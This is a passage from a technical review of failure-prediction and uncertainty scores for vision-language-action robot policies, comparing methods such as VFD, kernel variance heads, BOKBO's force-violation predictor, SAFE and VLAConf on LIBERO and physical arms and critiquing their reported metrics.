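Keller, Bloße and colleagues repeated the SmolVLA test in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* before any demonstrations were added and again after ten rounds of random additions. The scores ranked in the same order as before. VFD's average correlation was 0.75, ACE's was 0.43, and those of token entropy and perplexity were slightly negative.

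They added a score that needs only one policy and measures directly how far a scene lies from the training demonstrations. A policy turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that its later layers use to choose an action. Let z be the embedding of the new scene and Z the embeddings of the demonstrations' starting scenes. The kernel variance is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z), with k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²).

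The similarity k is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, and ℓ sets how quickly it falls with distance. K holds the similarities between demonstrations, so that ten near-copies of one scene don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. The small constant λ represents noise.

With a single demonstration, the formula reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ). If λ is 0.01, the score is 0.01 at the demonstration itself, 0.23 at a distance of half of ℓ, 0.64 at ℓ and 0.98 at twice ℓ. Far from all demonstrations, it approaches 1. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for unknown functions, and it doesn't depend on the demonstrated actions or on whether any rollout succeeded. It measures only how well the demonstrations cover a situation, and it can do that only if the embeddings keep different situations apart.

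Keller and colleagues attached two such heads to SmolVLA. KV-CTX reads the last layer of the vision-language part, and KV-DEC reads the last layer of the part that generates actions, always starting from the same noise. Their correlations with task success were 0.77 and 0.75, about the same as VFD's. KV-CTX took 0.8 minutes of GPU time to score 500 scenes and KV-DEC took 8.9, compared with 38.8 for VFD.

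But a much simpler score, the number of training demonstrations for each task, ranked the tasks at least as well as any of these, with a correlation of 0.82.

The design of the test largely explains this. Before the added data, three of the ten tasks had demonstrations, and the policy succeeded in 70–88% of rollouts on them. It almost always failed on the other seven, which had none. Any score that ranks all seven above the three will have an average correlation of at least 0.64, even if it orders the tasks within each group at random. The count itself reached 0.94 at this stage.

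ACE also did well at first, with a correlation of 0.72, because the policy's sampled actions happened to spread more widely on the seven unfamiliar tasks. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, ACE's correlation had fallen to 0.15, while VFD's was 0.66 and KV-CTX's was 0.69. A team that tested ACE only at the start could easily have concluded that it detects missing training data.

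Keller and colleagues found that, across all nine scores, the more closely a score followed the demonstration count, the more closely it followed task success, with a Pearson correlation above 0.99 before the data were added and 0.94 afterwards. Recognising coverage is still useful, because there is no count to look up when the robot encounters a task or scene for the first time.

### A score that never changes within a task

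Suppose a robot attempts four tasks ten times each, and a score gives the same value to every attempt at a task.

| Task | Score on every attempt | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bottle in the basket | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| Stack two bowls | 0.3 | 7 | 3 |
| Put the book in the rack | 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
| Put the mug in the microwave | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

The score ranks the tasks perfectly by success rate, with a Spearman correlation of −1. Pooling all 40 attempts gives an AUROC of 0.85, because most of the 400 pairs of a failure and a success come from different tasks. Only 60 pairs come from the same task, and the two scores in each of those pairs are tied, so the AUROC within every task is 0.5.

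An alarm with its threshold at 0.5 would catch 16 of the 20 failures and flag 4 of the 20 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. But it would do this by flagging every attempt at two of the tasks. It would stop the one successful attempt with the mug along with the nine failures, and it would never go off when the robot is about to drop the bottle.

Using a separate threshold for each task exposes the problem, because the constant score would never exceed a threshold calibrated on earlier successes at the same task, and the alarm would never sound. Römer and colleagues used separate thresholds and computed accuracy by task in their failure-detection trials, so recognising hard tasks can't explain VFD's results there. Recognising hard tasks could explain part of any AUROC computed on rollouts pooled from many tasks.

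### When the same starting scene gives different outcomes

To examine attempts within a task, Keller and colleagues ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting scenes per task. They then divided the variation in outcomes into differences between tasks, repeatable differences between scenes of the same task, and differences between runs from the same scene.

Before the added data, differences between tasks accounted for 71–76% of the variation, and repeatable differences between scenes accounted for only 3–7%. After ten rounds, tasks accounted for 27–37% and scenes for 20–25%. The remaining 44% came from executions that began in the same scene but ended differently, for example because the policy drew different starting noise.

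No score computed from the starting scene can predict that 44%. Suppose the policy fails 80% of the time from half of a task's starting scenes and 20% of the time from the other half. The scenes then explain 36% of the variation in outcomes within the task, close to the roughly one third that Keller and colleagues' figures imply. Even a score that identified the harder scenes perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.80.

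The actual scores were well below that. After ten rounds, the average AUROC for failures within a task was 0.61 for KV-DEC, 0.57 for KV-CTX, 0.55 for VFD and 0.54 for GU. The entropy-based scores, including ACE, stayed near or below chance. The scores also ranked the scenes' risk differently. The rank correlation between KV-CTX and VFD was 0.59 over all scenes but only about 0.26 within tasks, so alarms based on these two scores would often stop different attempts.

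Results on physical robots also vary between attempts. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), a diffusion policy's success rate was 31% when averaged over several samples and 48% when only the best sample counted. Some failures therefore happened in scenes where the same policy could have succeeded. But if every scene had a 31% chance of success, the better of just two independent tries would succeed 52% of the time. Since 48% is lower than that, some scenes must have been harder than others.

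### Handing uncertain scenes to a stronger policy

A correlation doesn't show whether a score leads to better decisions, so Keller and colleagues tested referral, in which a stronger policy takes over the scenes with the highest scores, much as a person might. They trained the stronger policy on all 40 LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded in about 80% of executions. The original policy succeeded in 24% before the added data and about half after ten rounds.

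They varied the share of referred scenes from none to all and measured how much the combined success rate exceeded that of random referral. They then divided this gain by the gain from an ideal order, chosen using the recorded outcomes. A result of 0 means no improvement over random referral, and 1 means the gain matches the ideal. The first results column averages both stages, and the second covers the stage after ten rounds.

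| Score | All scenes ranked together | Scenes ranked within each task |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration count | 0.52 | 0 |
| KV-DEC | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| KV-CTX | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| VFD | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| GU | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| ACE | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The count did as well as the best learned scores when scenes from all tasks were ranked together for referral, although it can't distinguish between two scenes of the same task. Within tasks, only KV-DEC's gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

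The ideal order can't be achieved in practice because it uses the random part of the recorded outcomes. For a more realistic reference, Keller and colleagues ranked scenes by how much the supervisor improved on the original policy in one execution, then tested that ranking on the other two, where it reached 0.27. A trial run of both policies therefore predicted the next attempt better than any of the scores did, but still poorly.

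### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

The standard starting scenes of a LIBERO task differ little, so Keller and colleagues also altered the instruction, the camera images, the objects or the robot's state. For these tests, they trained new policies on all ten tasks and added heads that take a single input before the network mixes it with the others. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating altered scenes from unaltered ones of the same task, which does not measure how well the score predicts failure.

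| Change | Best single-input head | KV-CTX | KV-DEC | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly reworded instruction | 1.00 (instruction) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One typing error in the instruction | 1.00 (instruction) | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 (wrist camera) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Main camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 0.91 (main camera) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Noise on both camera images | 0.82 (wrist camera) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
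| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.92 (wrist camera) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 1.00 (robot state) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction for objects not in the scene | 0.50 (all) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The single-input heads can help locate a fault. The head for the robot's state detected every wrong position report, while KV-CTX detected none. But these heads can't detect a mismatch between two familiar inputs, such as a known instruction that names objects missing from a known scene. Only a head that reads features already combining the inputs can detect such a mismatch.

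Changes that were easier to detect generally reduced success more. The rank correlation between detection and the drop in success was 0.75 to 0.79 for KV-DEC, KV-CTX and VFD. Römer and colleagues found a similar trend when they reworded instructions in five steps, for example from "put both moka pots on the stove" to a version with "cooktop". Success fell more steadily with rising VFD than with the other scores.

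There were large exceptions, however. The noise on the camera images raised the wrist camera's score with no measured loss of success. Among the changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, some lowered the policy's success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made it fail every time. The policy succeeded in 79% of unaltered rollouts, so an alarm on the milder changes would mostly have stopped attempts that were going to succeed. KV-DEC detected some rearrangements of the scene only moderately well, even though they lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

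Keller and colleagues then repeated the referral test with 12 of these changes and a supervisor trained to handle them. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of executions and the original policy in none. With strongly reworded instructions, the supervisor succeeded in 58% and the original policy in 13%. But when something partly hid the target object, referral lowered the success rate by nine percentage points, because the supervisor did worse than the policy it replaced.

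Within tasks, KV-DEC now achieved 0.46 of the ideal gain, and KV-CTX and VFD each achieved 0.40. The AUROC for failures rose to between 0.75 and 0.79. These scores can be useful within a task if something visible makes some attempts much harder, but the result doesn't show that they can separate two attempts made under the same conditions. A score that gave one value to every attempt with a blacked-out camera and a lower value to every attempt in a normal scene would also do well on this test, for the same reason that the constant score did well across tasks.

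### Judging one attempt at a time

A score that mainly ranks tasks is useful for deciding which tasks to give a robot and where to collect more data. When Römer and colleagues used VFD to choose which tasks to demonstrate next, the final success rate was 11.1 percentage points higher than with tasks chosen evenly. Using VFD to choose the starting scenes within those tasks added only 3.4 points over random scenes. They acknowledge that a scene can look simple and still be hard, for example because of how objects behave on contact.

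A monitor has to watch a particular attempt to decide whether to stop it. Much of the 44% that a starting scene can't predict may become visible once the gripper slips or the arm drifts off course.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) controls for differences in task, conditions and rollout length. It compares failures only with successes at the same task under the same conditions, such as dimmed light, and takes each rollout's highest score up to the length of the task's shortest recorded rollout. Without that cut-off, a timer would have caught every failure on LIBERO-Spatial with about 10% false alarms; the cut-off brings the timer's AUROC to exactly 0.5, no better than chance.

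Under these rules, a score for how unfamiliar the policy's internal features were, computed throughout the rollout without failure labels, had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81 on six sets of simulated tasks. The policy was SmolVLA, which Keller and colleagues also tested, but the conditions differed too much to compare these results directly with their 0.61. Some warnings may have come too late to prevent failure, since Jadhav and colleagues didn't determine when each failure became unavoidable.

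*EgoOddball* (2026) reports a similar gain early in an attempt. A quarter of the way through one task with a carrot, a predictor that used only the task and the elapsed time had an AUROC of 0.5. Adding the robot's state and actions raised it to 0.79, though on only 64 rollouts.

How high the AUROC within tasks must be depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for language models that work on software and other computer tasks. Stopping runs early saved computation only once the AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. A 
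score based only on how hard each task was for each model had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945 but exactly 0.5 within tasks. A robot operator might accept a lower AUROC within tasks where a failure breaks something and a false alarm takes up a few seconds of a person's time.

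## Scores trained on labelled outcomes

A more direct way to get a warning is to record many attempts, label the ones that went wrong, and train a small model to predict the label. The score then estimates the risk of the labelled event, whether or not the policy is uncertain. For example, a policy that confidently crushes bottles has low entropy but should get a high predicted risk. This method requires someone to define the event, and the robot has to cause it often enough for the model to learn to predict it.

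### Setting a force limit

In BOKBO, the abstention system of Singh and colleagues, a decision counts as a violation if the contact force exceeds a limit set for each task. These limits replaced a single 50-newton limit, which even the human demonstrators often exceeded, and lowered the measured violation rate from 45% to 8.6%. The formula is

limit = max(50 N, F99 + 10 N).

To find F99, Singh and colleagues replay a task's 50 demonstrations, note the highest force in each, and take the 99th percentile.

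| Object | F99 (N) | Limit (N) | Candidates over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese | 28 | 50 | 0.0% |
| Alphabet soup | 51 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Milk | 64 | 74 | 9.8% |
| Tomato sauce | 71 | 81 | 16.3% |
| Ketchup | 89 | 99 | 15.2% |
| Butter | 250 | 260 | 1.7% |

The rates for all ten tasks average 4.9%, not 8.6%. Both figures can be right only if about 60% of the candidates, rather than 30%, came from the milk, tomato sauce and ketchup tasks.

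A limit set close to the forces experts use tests whether a force is typical, but a typical force can still be unsafe. The butter limit of 260 newtons is about the weight of a 26-kilogram object. Either the simulator exaggerates the force or the demonstrators pressed very hard, and the formula uses the recorded force in both cases. Demonstrators in a simulator also have little reason to be gentle, since they can't damage real objects. For cream cheese, the 50-newton minimum allows almost twice the force that the experts used.

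The limits for the second policy, π0-FAST, are harder to defend. The butter limit rises to 323 newtons, which Singh and colleagues attribute to how π0-FAST grips heavy objects. But limits based on human demonstrations wouldn't depend on the policy under test, so these seem to come from the policy's own forces. A policy that grips harder would then get a looser limit, and a 300-newton squeeze would be a violation for one policy but not the other.

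### BOKBO's violation predictor

The predictor takes 965 numbers as input. DINOv2, a pretrained image network, supplies 768 of them from the two camera images. The rest describe the robot's state (8), the candidate action chunk, the policy's original chunk and the difference between them (56 each), the task (16) and auxiliary quantities (5). Two small hidden layers turn these into one score. The predictor has about 128,000 adjustable weights and trains in two minutes.

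Violations are rare, so the training loss gives each one 12 times the weight of a safe decision, which inflates the scores. An ideally trained network would score an action with an 8.6% risk of violation at about 0.53, so the score can't be read as a probability. The conformal threshold isn't affected, because it depends only on how the scores rank the decisions.

The larger experiment used 500 decisions for training, 375 for calibration and 375 for testing. At the overall violation rate, the training set would contain only about 43 violations.

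| Rule | Violations among executed actions (median) | 5th to 95th percentile | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 8.6% | not given | 100% |
| Ordinary held-out threshold | 3.4% | 2.0–14.3% | 79% |
| Conformal threshold | 3.1% | 1.8–6.1% | 80% |
| Conformal threshold for each task | 3.4% | 2.2–5.8% | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of violations | 0% | not given | 91% |

Out of 1,000 decisions, the conformal rule would decline about 200, of which roughly 61 would have been violations and 139 safe. It would therefore stop about 71% of violations and 15% of safe actions. Singh and colleagues state that the rule achieves 87% of the safety improvement possible with perfect knowledge, but the drop in the violation rate from 8.6% to 3.1% is 64% of the way to zero.

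Task success rose slightly, from 68% to 71%. The 71% presumably excludes abstentions, since declining an action can't complete a task. If so, successes fell from 68% to about 57% of all decisions.

### What the score adds and what the threshold adds

The ordinary and conformal thresholds use the same predictor, so comparing their results isolates the effect of the conformal step. Violations fell by 5.5 percentage points in total. The learned score with an ordinary threshold accounts for 5.2 of those points, and the conformal step accounts for the other 0.3.

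The conformal threshold gave more consistent results than the ordinary threshold, which left more violations than no abstention on the worst splits of the data. But the ordinary threshold was chosen using only a quarter of the calibration set, or about 94 decisions, with a requirement to execute at least 80% of them. Some of its instability may come from having less data. A fair comparison would give both rules the same recordings.

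Changing the score while keeping the conformal step has a much larger effect. In the smaller experiment, with 250 decisions, the violation rate among executed actions stayed within the 5% target on 86% of splits with the learned score, 15% with the confidence proxy and 12% with disagreement. Confidence and disagreement mostly measured the added noise, so a threshold on either could barely separate violating actions from safe ones. With the learned score and 1,250 decisions, the share of splits within the target rose to 94%. These results are measurements, not guarantees, because BOKBO's theorem wrongly treats a bound on the joint rate as a bound on the conditional rate. In ten trials that each used a single split, as a real deployment would, the violation rate ranged from 1.2% to 7.1%.

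Other work also combines a learned score with conformal calibration. In learnable conformal prediction, Kumar and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed nonconformity score with one that a network learns from context. Yuan and colleagues (2026) calibrate an external verifier, a scorer separate from the policy. In both designs, as in BOKBO, the quality of the warning depends on the score.

### New conditions, tasks and policies

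With one threshold for all tasks, the ketchup, milk and tomato sauce tasks accounted for 87% of the cases in which a task exceeded the target. With a separate threshold for each task, the worst task stayed within the target in 93% of splits, up from 71%, but the execution rate fell from 80% to 74%. These thresholds ranged from 0.041 for ketchup to 0.78 for cream cheese.

Singh and colleagues also changed the conditions while keeping the noise the same. One change was what they call a "temperature shift", which in LIBERO-PRO's naming is a change in the object's position. They met the target on 81% of splits under this shift, 78% when they calibrated on five objects and tested on the other five, and 79% when they calibrated on LIBERO-Object and tested on LIBERO-Spatial. The median violation rates were 3.8% to 4.4%, compared with 2.7% under the original conditions.

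Tasks missing from the predictor's training data were harder. When the predictor was trained on the other seven tasks, the violation rate reportedly met the target on 74% of splits for tomato sauce, 71% for milk and 42% for ketchup. Singh and colleagues count tomato sauce and milk as successes, but the median violation rates for those tasks were 5.2% and 5.7%. A median above 5% means at least half of the splits missed the target, so the reported percentages of splits and the medians can't both be right.

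The predictor also transfers poorly between policies. It met the target on 42% of splits when trained on OpenVLA-OFT and applied to π0-FAST, compared with 84% after retraining. A team that replaces its policy therefore needs new labelled violations as well as a new threshold.

### Reading the policy's internal features

*SAFE* trains a detector to recognise task failure from the features in a VLA's last layer. These features are a long list of numbers that summarise the images, the instruction and the robot's state, and the VLA uses them to produce its action. When π0-FAST was failing on LIBERO-10, its features tended to fall in one region, even across different tasks.

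The detector is a network with one or two layers. One version, SAFE-MLP, scores each moment between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total over the rollout. The other, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with memory. Both train on rollouts that are each labelled as a success or a failure, and both add less than a millisecond per decision. The table gives the AUROC on tasks not in the detector's training data.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
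|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum negative log-likelihood of the tokens | 0.54 | 0.69 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Distance to features of past successes and failures | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The token score is the best of the four that *SAFE* tested on these tasks. On the two policies where it applies, it averages 0.62, compared with 0.77 for SAFE-MLP. SAFE-MLP's advantage over action variance is less consistent, and variance did slightly better on π0 in LIBERO. A simple distance score also comes close to the trained detectors. It compares how far a new moment lies, in the feature space, from past successes and from past failures. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the features and the labelled failures rather than from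 the network trained on them.

### Which part of a failed rollout is a failure

*SAFE* labels every moment of a failed rollout as a failure. If a robot works normally for 30 decisions, then drops a bottle and continues for another ten, three quarters of the failure labels are applied to normal behaviour.

Park and colleagues' method, Hide-and-Seek, avoids this without labels for when the failure began. It trains the detector on pairs of failed and successful rollouts so that the highest score in the failure exceeds the highest score in the success by a set margin. The score therefore needs to be high at only one moment in each failed rollout. A second part of the loss treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

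Park and colleagues' network reached a balanced accuracy of 83% on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with OpenVLA, compared with 78% for SAFE-MLP, 60% for action-chunk entropy and 49–53% for the token scores. When they kept the network but gave every moment in a rollout the label of the whole rollout, accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. These results are averages over target false-alarm rates of 15% to 25%, which many operators would find too high.

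*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses human labels of when the failure starts, but only for a few rollouts. A detector is first trained on automatic labels computed from the size of the actions and the disagreement between successive chunks. People then annotate the rollouts on which this detector is least certain, up to 15% of those recorded for three tasks, or about 22. For π0 on seven unseen tasks, the AUROC for telling failing moments from normal ones was 0.905, compared with 0.766 for SAFE-MLP. For OpenVLA, the method did not improve on SAFE-LSTM (0.665 compared with 0.677).

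The automatic labels alone gave an AUROC of 0.31 for π0, meaning they usually ranked failures as safer than successes. The formula adds the size of the actions to the failure score, so a robot that freezes gets a low score because it barely moves. The human labels corrected this, and choosing uncertain rollouts instead of random ones raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.905.

Ma and colleagues don't include a baseline that uses only elapsed time. Such a baseline would help in judging these figures, since failed LIBERO rollouts run to the time limit. If successes ended by decision 25, and failures began there and ran to decision 50, elapsed time alone would separate the two sets of moments perfectly.

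### Predicting the chance of success

The early labels in a failed rollout are wrong if the score is meant to show that the robot is failing now. But if the score is meant to give the probability that the rollout will eventually fail, the final outcome is the right label for every moment. For example, if a normal-looking situation leads to success in seven rollouts and failure in three, the correct forecast is a 30% chance of failure, and training on all ten outcomes produces that forecast.

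In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested whether OpenVLA's token probabilities could serve as such a forecast. They averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the first movement and compared the result with how often the robot succeeded. Averaging this confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut the calibration error (the typical gap between forecast and success rate) by more than 20% on average. The error differed by up to a factor of five between dimensions of the action, such as rotation and the gripper command. Correcting each dimension separately, using labelled rollouts, worked better than applying one correction to all of them.

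A well-calibrated forecast may still be unable to identify failures, as Zollo and Zemel acknowledge. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time could report 80% confidence before every rollout and have no calibration error. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), also depends on how well the forecast separates successes from failures. The table compares Zollo and Zemel's results with a constant forecast equal to OpenVLA's success rate, and lower values are better.

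| Tasks | Token confidence | Averaged over 20 rewordings | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |

The rewordings brought confidence closer to the average success rate, but the forecasts were still about as good as a constant, or worse.

Token probabilities are more useful when a model has learned from task outcomes which probabilities matter. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, point out that a policy may be unsure whether to open or close an empty gripper while the arm is moving, even though the choice doesn't affect the task. They train a small network with memory on the sequence of action probabilities.

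Their training rule comes from reinforcement learning. The usual approach moves every forecast in a rollout towards the final outcome. Temporal-difference training instead moves each forecast towards the next one, and only the last towards the outcome. Suppose situation A always leads to situation B. In the recordings, A appears twice, both times before a failure, and B appears 20 times, ten of them before a success. The usual approach gives A a 0% chance of success. Temporal-difference training gives it about 50%, because it also uses the other 18 visits to B.

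On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with OpenVLA, the Brier score was 0.197 for this network and 0.255 for SAFE-LSTM, which reads the policy's internal features. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The temporal-difference rule accounts for little of the gap between the networks, since this one scored 0.206 with the usual loss. The rule mattered much more on a physical WidowX arm, where it lowered the Brier score from 0.344 to 0.192. All the WidowX rollouts had the same length, so elapsed time can't explain that result. Elapsed time could have helped on LIBERO, where failed rollouts are longer and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared rollouts at equal fractions of their own length.

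### The cost of collecting failures

*SAFE* used 390 failed rollouts on a physical arm, 30 for each of 13 tasks. Collecting failures this way may be acceptable with plastic cups and blocks, but not with glass or near people. Collecting them in simulation avoids the danger, though nobody has yet shown that BOKBO's predictor works on a physical robot.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for recorded failures by learning the score from successful demonstrations alone. It assigns each recorded moment a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict the list from the policy's internal features and the time step. If n recorded moments look the same, the best prediction is the average of their n lists, and the average square of its entries is about 1/n. This average square is 1 for a moment that occurs once, about 0.25 for one that occurs four times and about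 0.01 for one that occurs 100 times, so a large value means that successful demonstrations rarely contained such a moment.

The score is learned from successes only. Outcome labels are then used to fit two numbers that convert it into a probability, which can't change how the scores are ranked. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the score's AUROC for failures was 0.876, compared with 0.731 for logistic regression trained directly on labelled outcomes.

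Elapsed time may also explain some of this result. On OpenVLA-OFT, giving the network the time step improved the Brier score from 0.169 to 0.161 before the start and from 0.166 to 0.107 halfway through. If "halfway" means half of each rollout's own length, the network can partly infer from the time step which rollouts will run to the limit.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the score could improve the robot's success rate by having a stronger policy take over flagged rollouts for up to four action chunks. With help in 10% of 300 rollouts, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Calling for help at a fixed time gave 91.0% success with slightly fewer calls. But the researchers chose which rollouts to help after seeing each one's highest score over a complete run, which a live monitor couldn't do. With help in about 30% of rollouts, calling at a fixed time did better than using the score,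 with 94.0% success compared with 92.0%.

Results on a physical Franka arm were weaker. The Brier scores for placing a cup, putting a toy duck in a cooker and folding a towel were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. A constant forecast equal to each task's success rate would have had lower, and therefore better, scores of 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250.

### Unseen tasks and task identity

A detector trained on several tasks might learn which tasks usually fail instead of what failure looks like. BOKBO's predictor may have done this to some extent. In the seven tasks other than ketchup, milk and tomato sauce, only about 1.1% of candidates broke the force limit. Refusing those three tasks every time would require no predictor and would still execute 70% of decisions if the tasks were equally common. With a single threshold, BOKBO executed 80%, with violations in 3.1%. But the predictor did learn more than task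 identity. Adding task identity to a version with very coarse images reduced the share of splits within the target from 62% to 56%, while adding the DINOv2 features raised it to 86%. The better features also raised the AUROC within the ketchup task by 0.12.

Testing on unseen tasks prevents a detector from memorising each task's failure rate.

| Detector and test | Measure | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
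|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP, OpenVLA in simulation | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SAFE-MLP, π0-FAST on a physical arm | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Hide-and-Seek, π0.5 in simulation (VLABench) | Balanced accuracy | 86% | 71% |
| Hide-and-Seek, π0.5 on a physical arm, cube tasks | Balanced accuracy | 97% | 91% |
| Hide-and-Seek, π0.5 on a physical arm, kitchen tasks | Balanced accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| FailureSpot, π0 in simulation | AUROC for moments | 0.95 | 0.91 |

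Every task in the second row's test had 30 successes and 30 failures, so a detector that recognised only the task would have an AUROC of 0.5. SAFE-MLP's 0.87 on seen tasks therefore reflects differences between attempts, but SAFE-MLP lost most of that ability on new tasks. In simulation, success rates differ between tasks, so a detector can also raise its pooled AUROC by recognising hard tasks, as the demonstration count did in the ranking tests.

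Transfer probably also depends on how many tasks the detector was trained on. *SAFE* trained on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on three. Ma and colleagues trained on three and tested on seven, and SAFE-MLP's AUROC for whole rollouts on unseen tasks was 0.55 with OpenVLA, compared with 0.73 in the original test, and 0.70 with π0-FAST, compared with 0.80.

The alarm threshold doesn't transfer reliably to unseen tasks either. *SAFE* calibrated it on successful runs of seen tasks, and the false-alarm rate was above the target on three of five sets of unseen tasks.

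### Failures that nobody labelled

Labels cover only the harms that their designers defined. BOKBO's labels depend almost entirely on force, so the predictor would learn that gently tipping over an open carton of milk is safe. *SAFE*, Hide-and-Seek and FailureSpot predict task failure, so their labels leave out safety violations in successful rollouts.

Failures also differ between policies. Ma and colleagues found that π0 often repeated unsuccessful grasps, π0-FAST swung its arm about, and OpenVLA tended to stall. A detector trained on stalls has no labelled examples of swinging. The tests on unseen tasks don't show whether it would recognise swinging anyway, because the same policy may fail in the same way on a new task. Researchers could remove one kind of failure from the training data and test the detector on that kind alone.

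VLAConf's score could respond to a new kind of failure, since it rises whenever a moment is unlike the successful demonstrations, but it would also rise for harmless changes. The two numbers that turn the score into a probability come from past outcomes. For the tests on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, Huang and colleagues set those numbers again using labelled rollouts from the changed conditions. A robot wouldn't have those rollouts when it first encounters an unexpected change.
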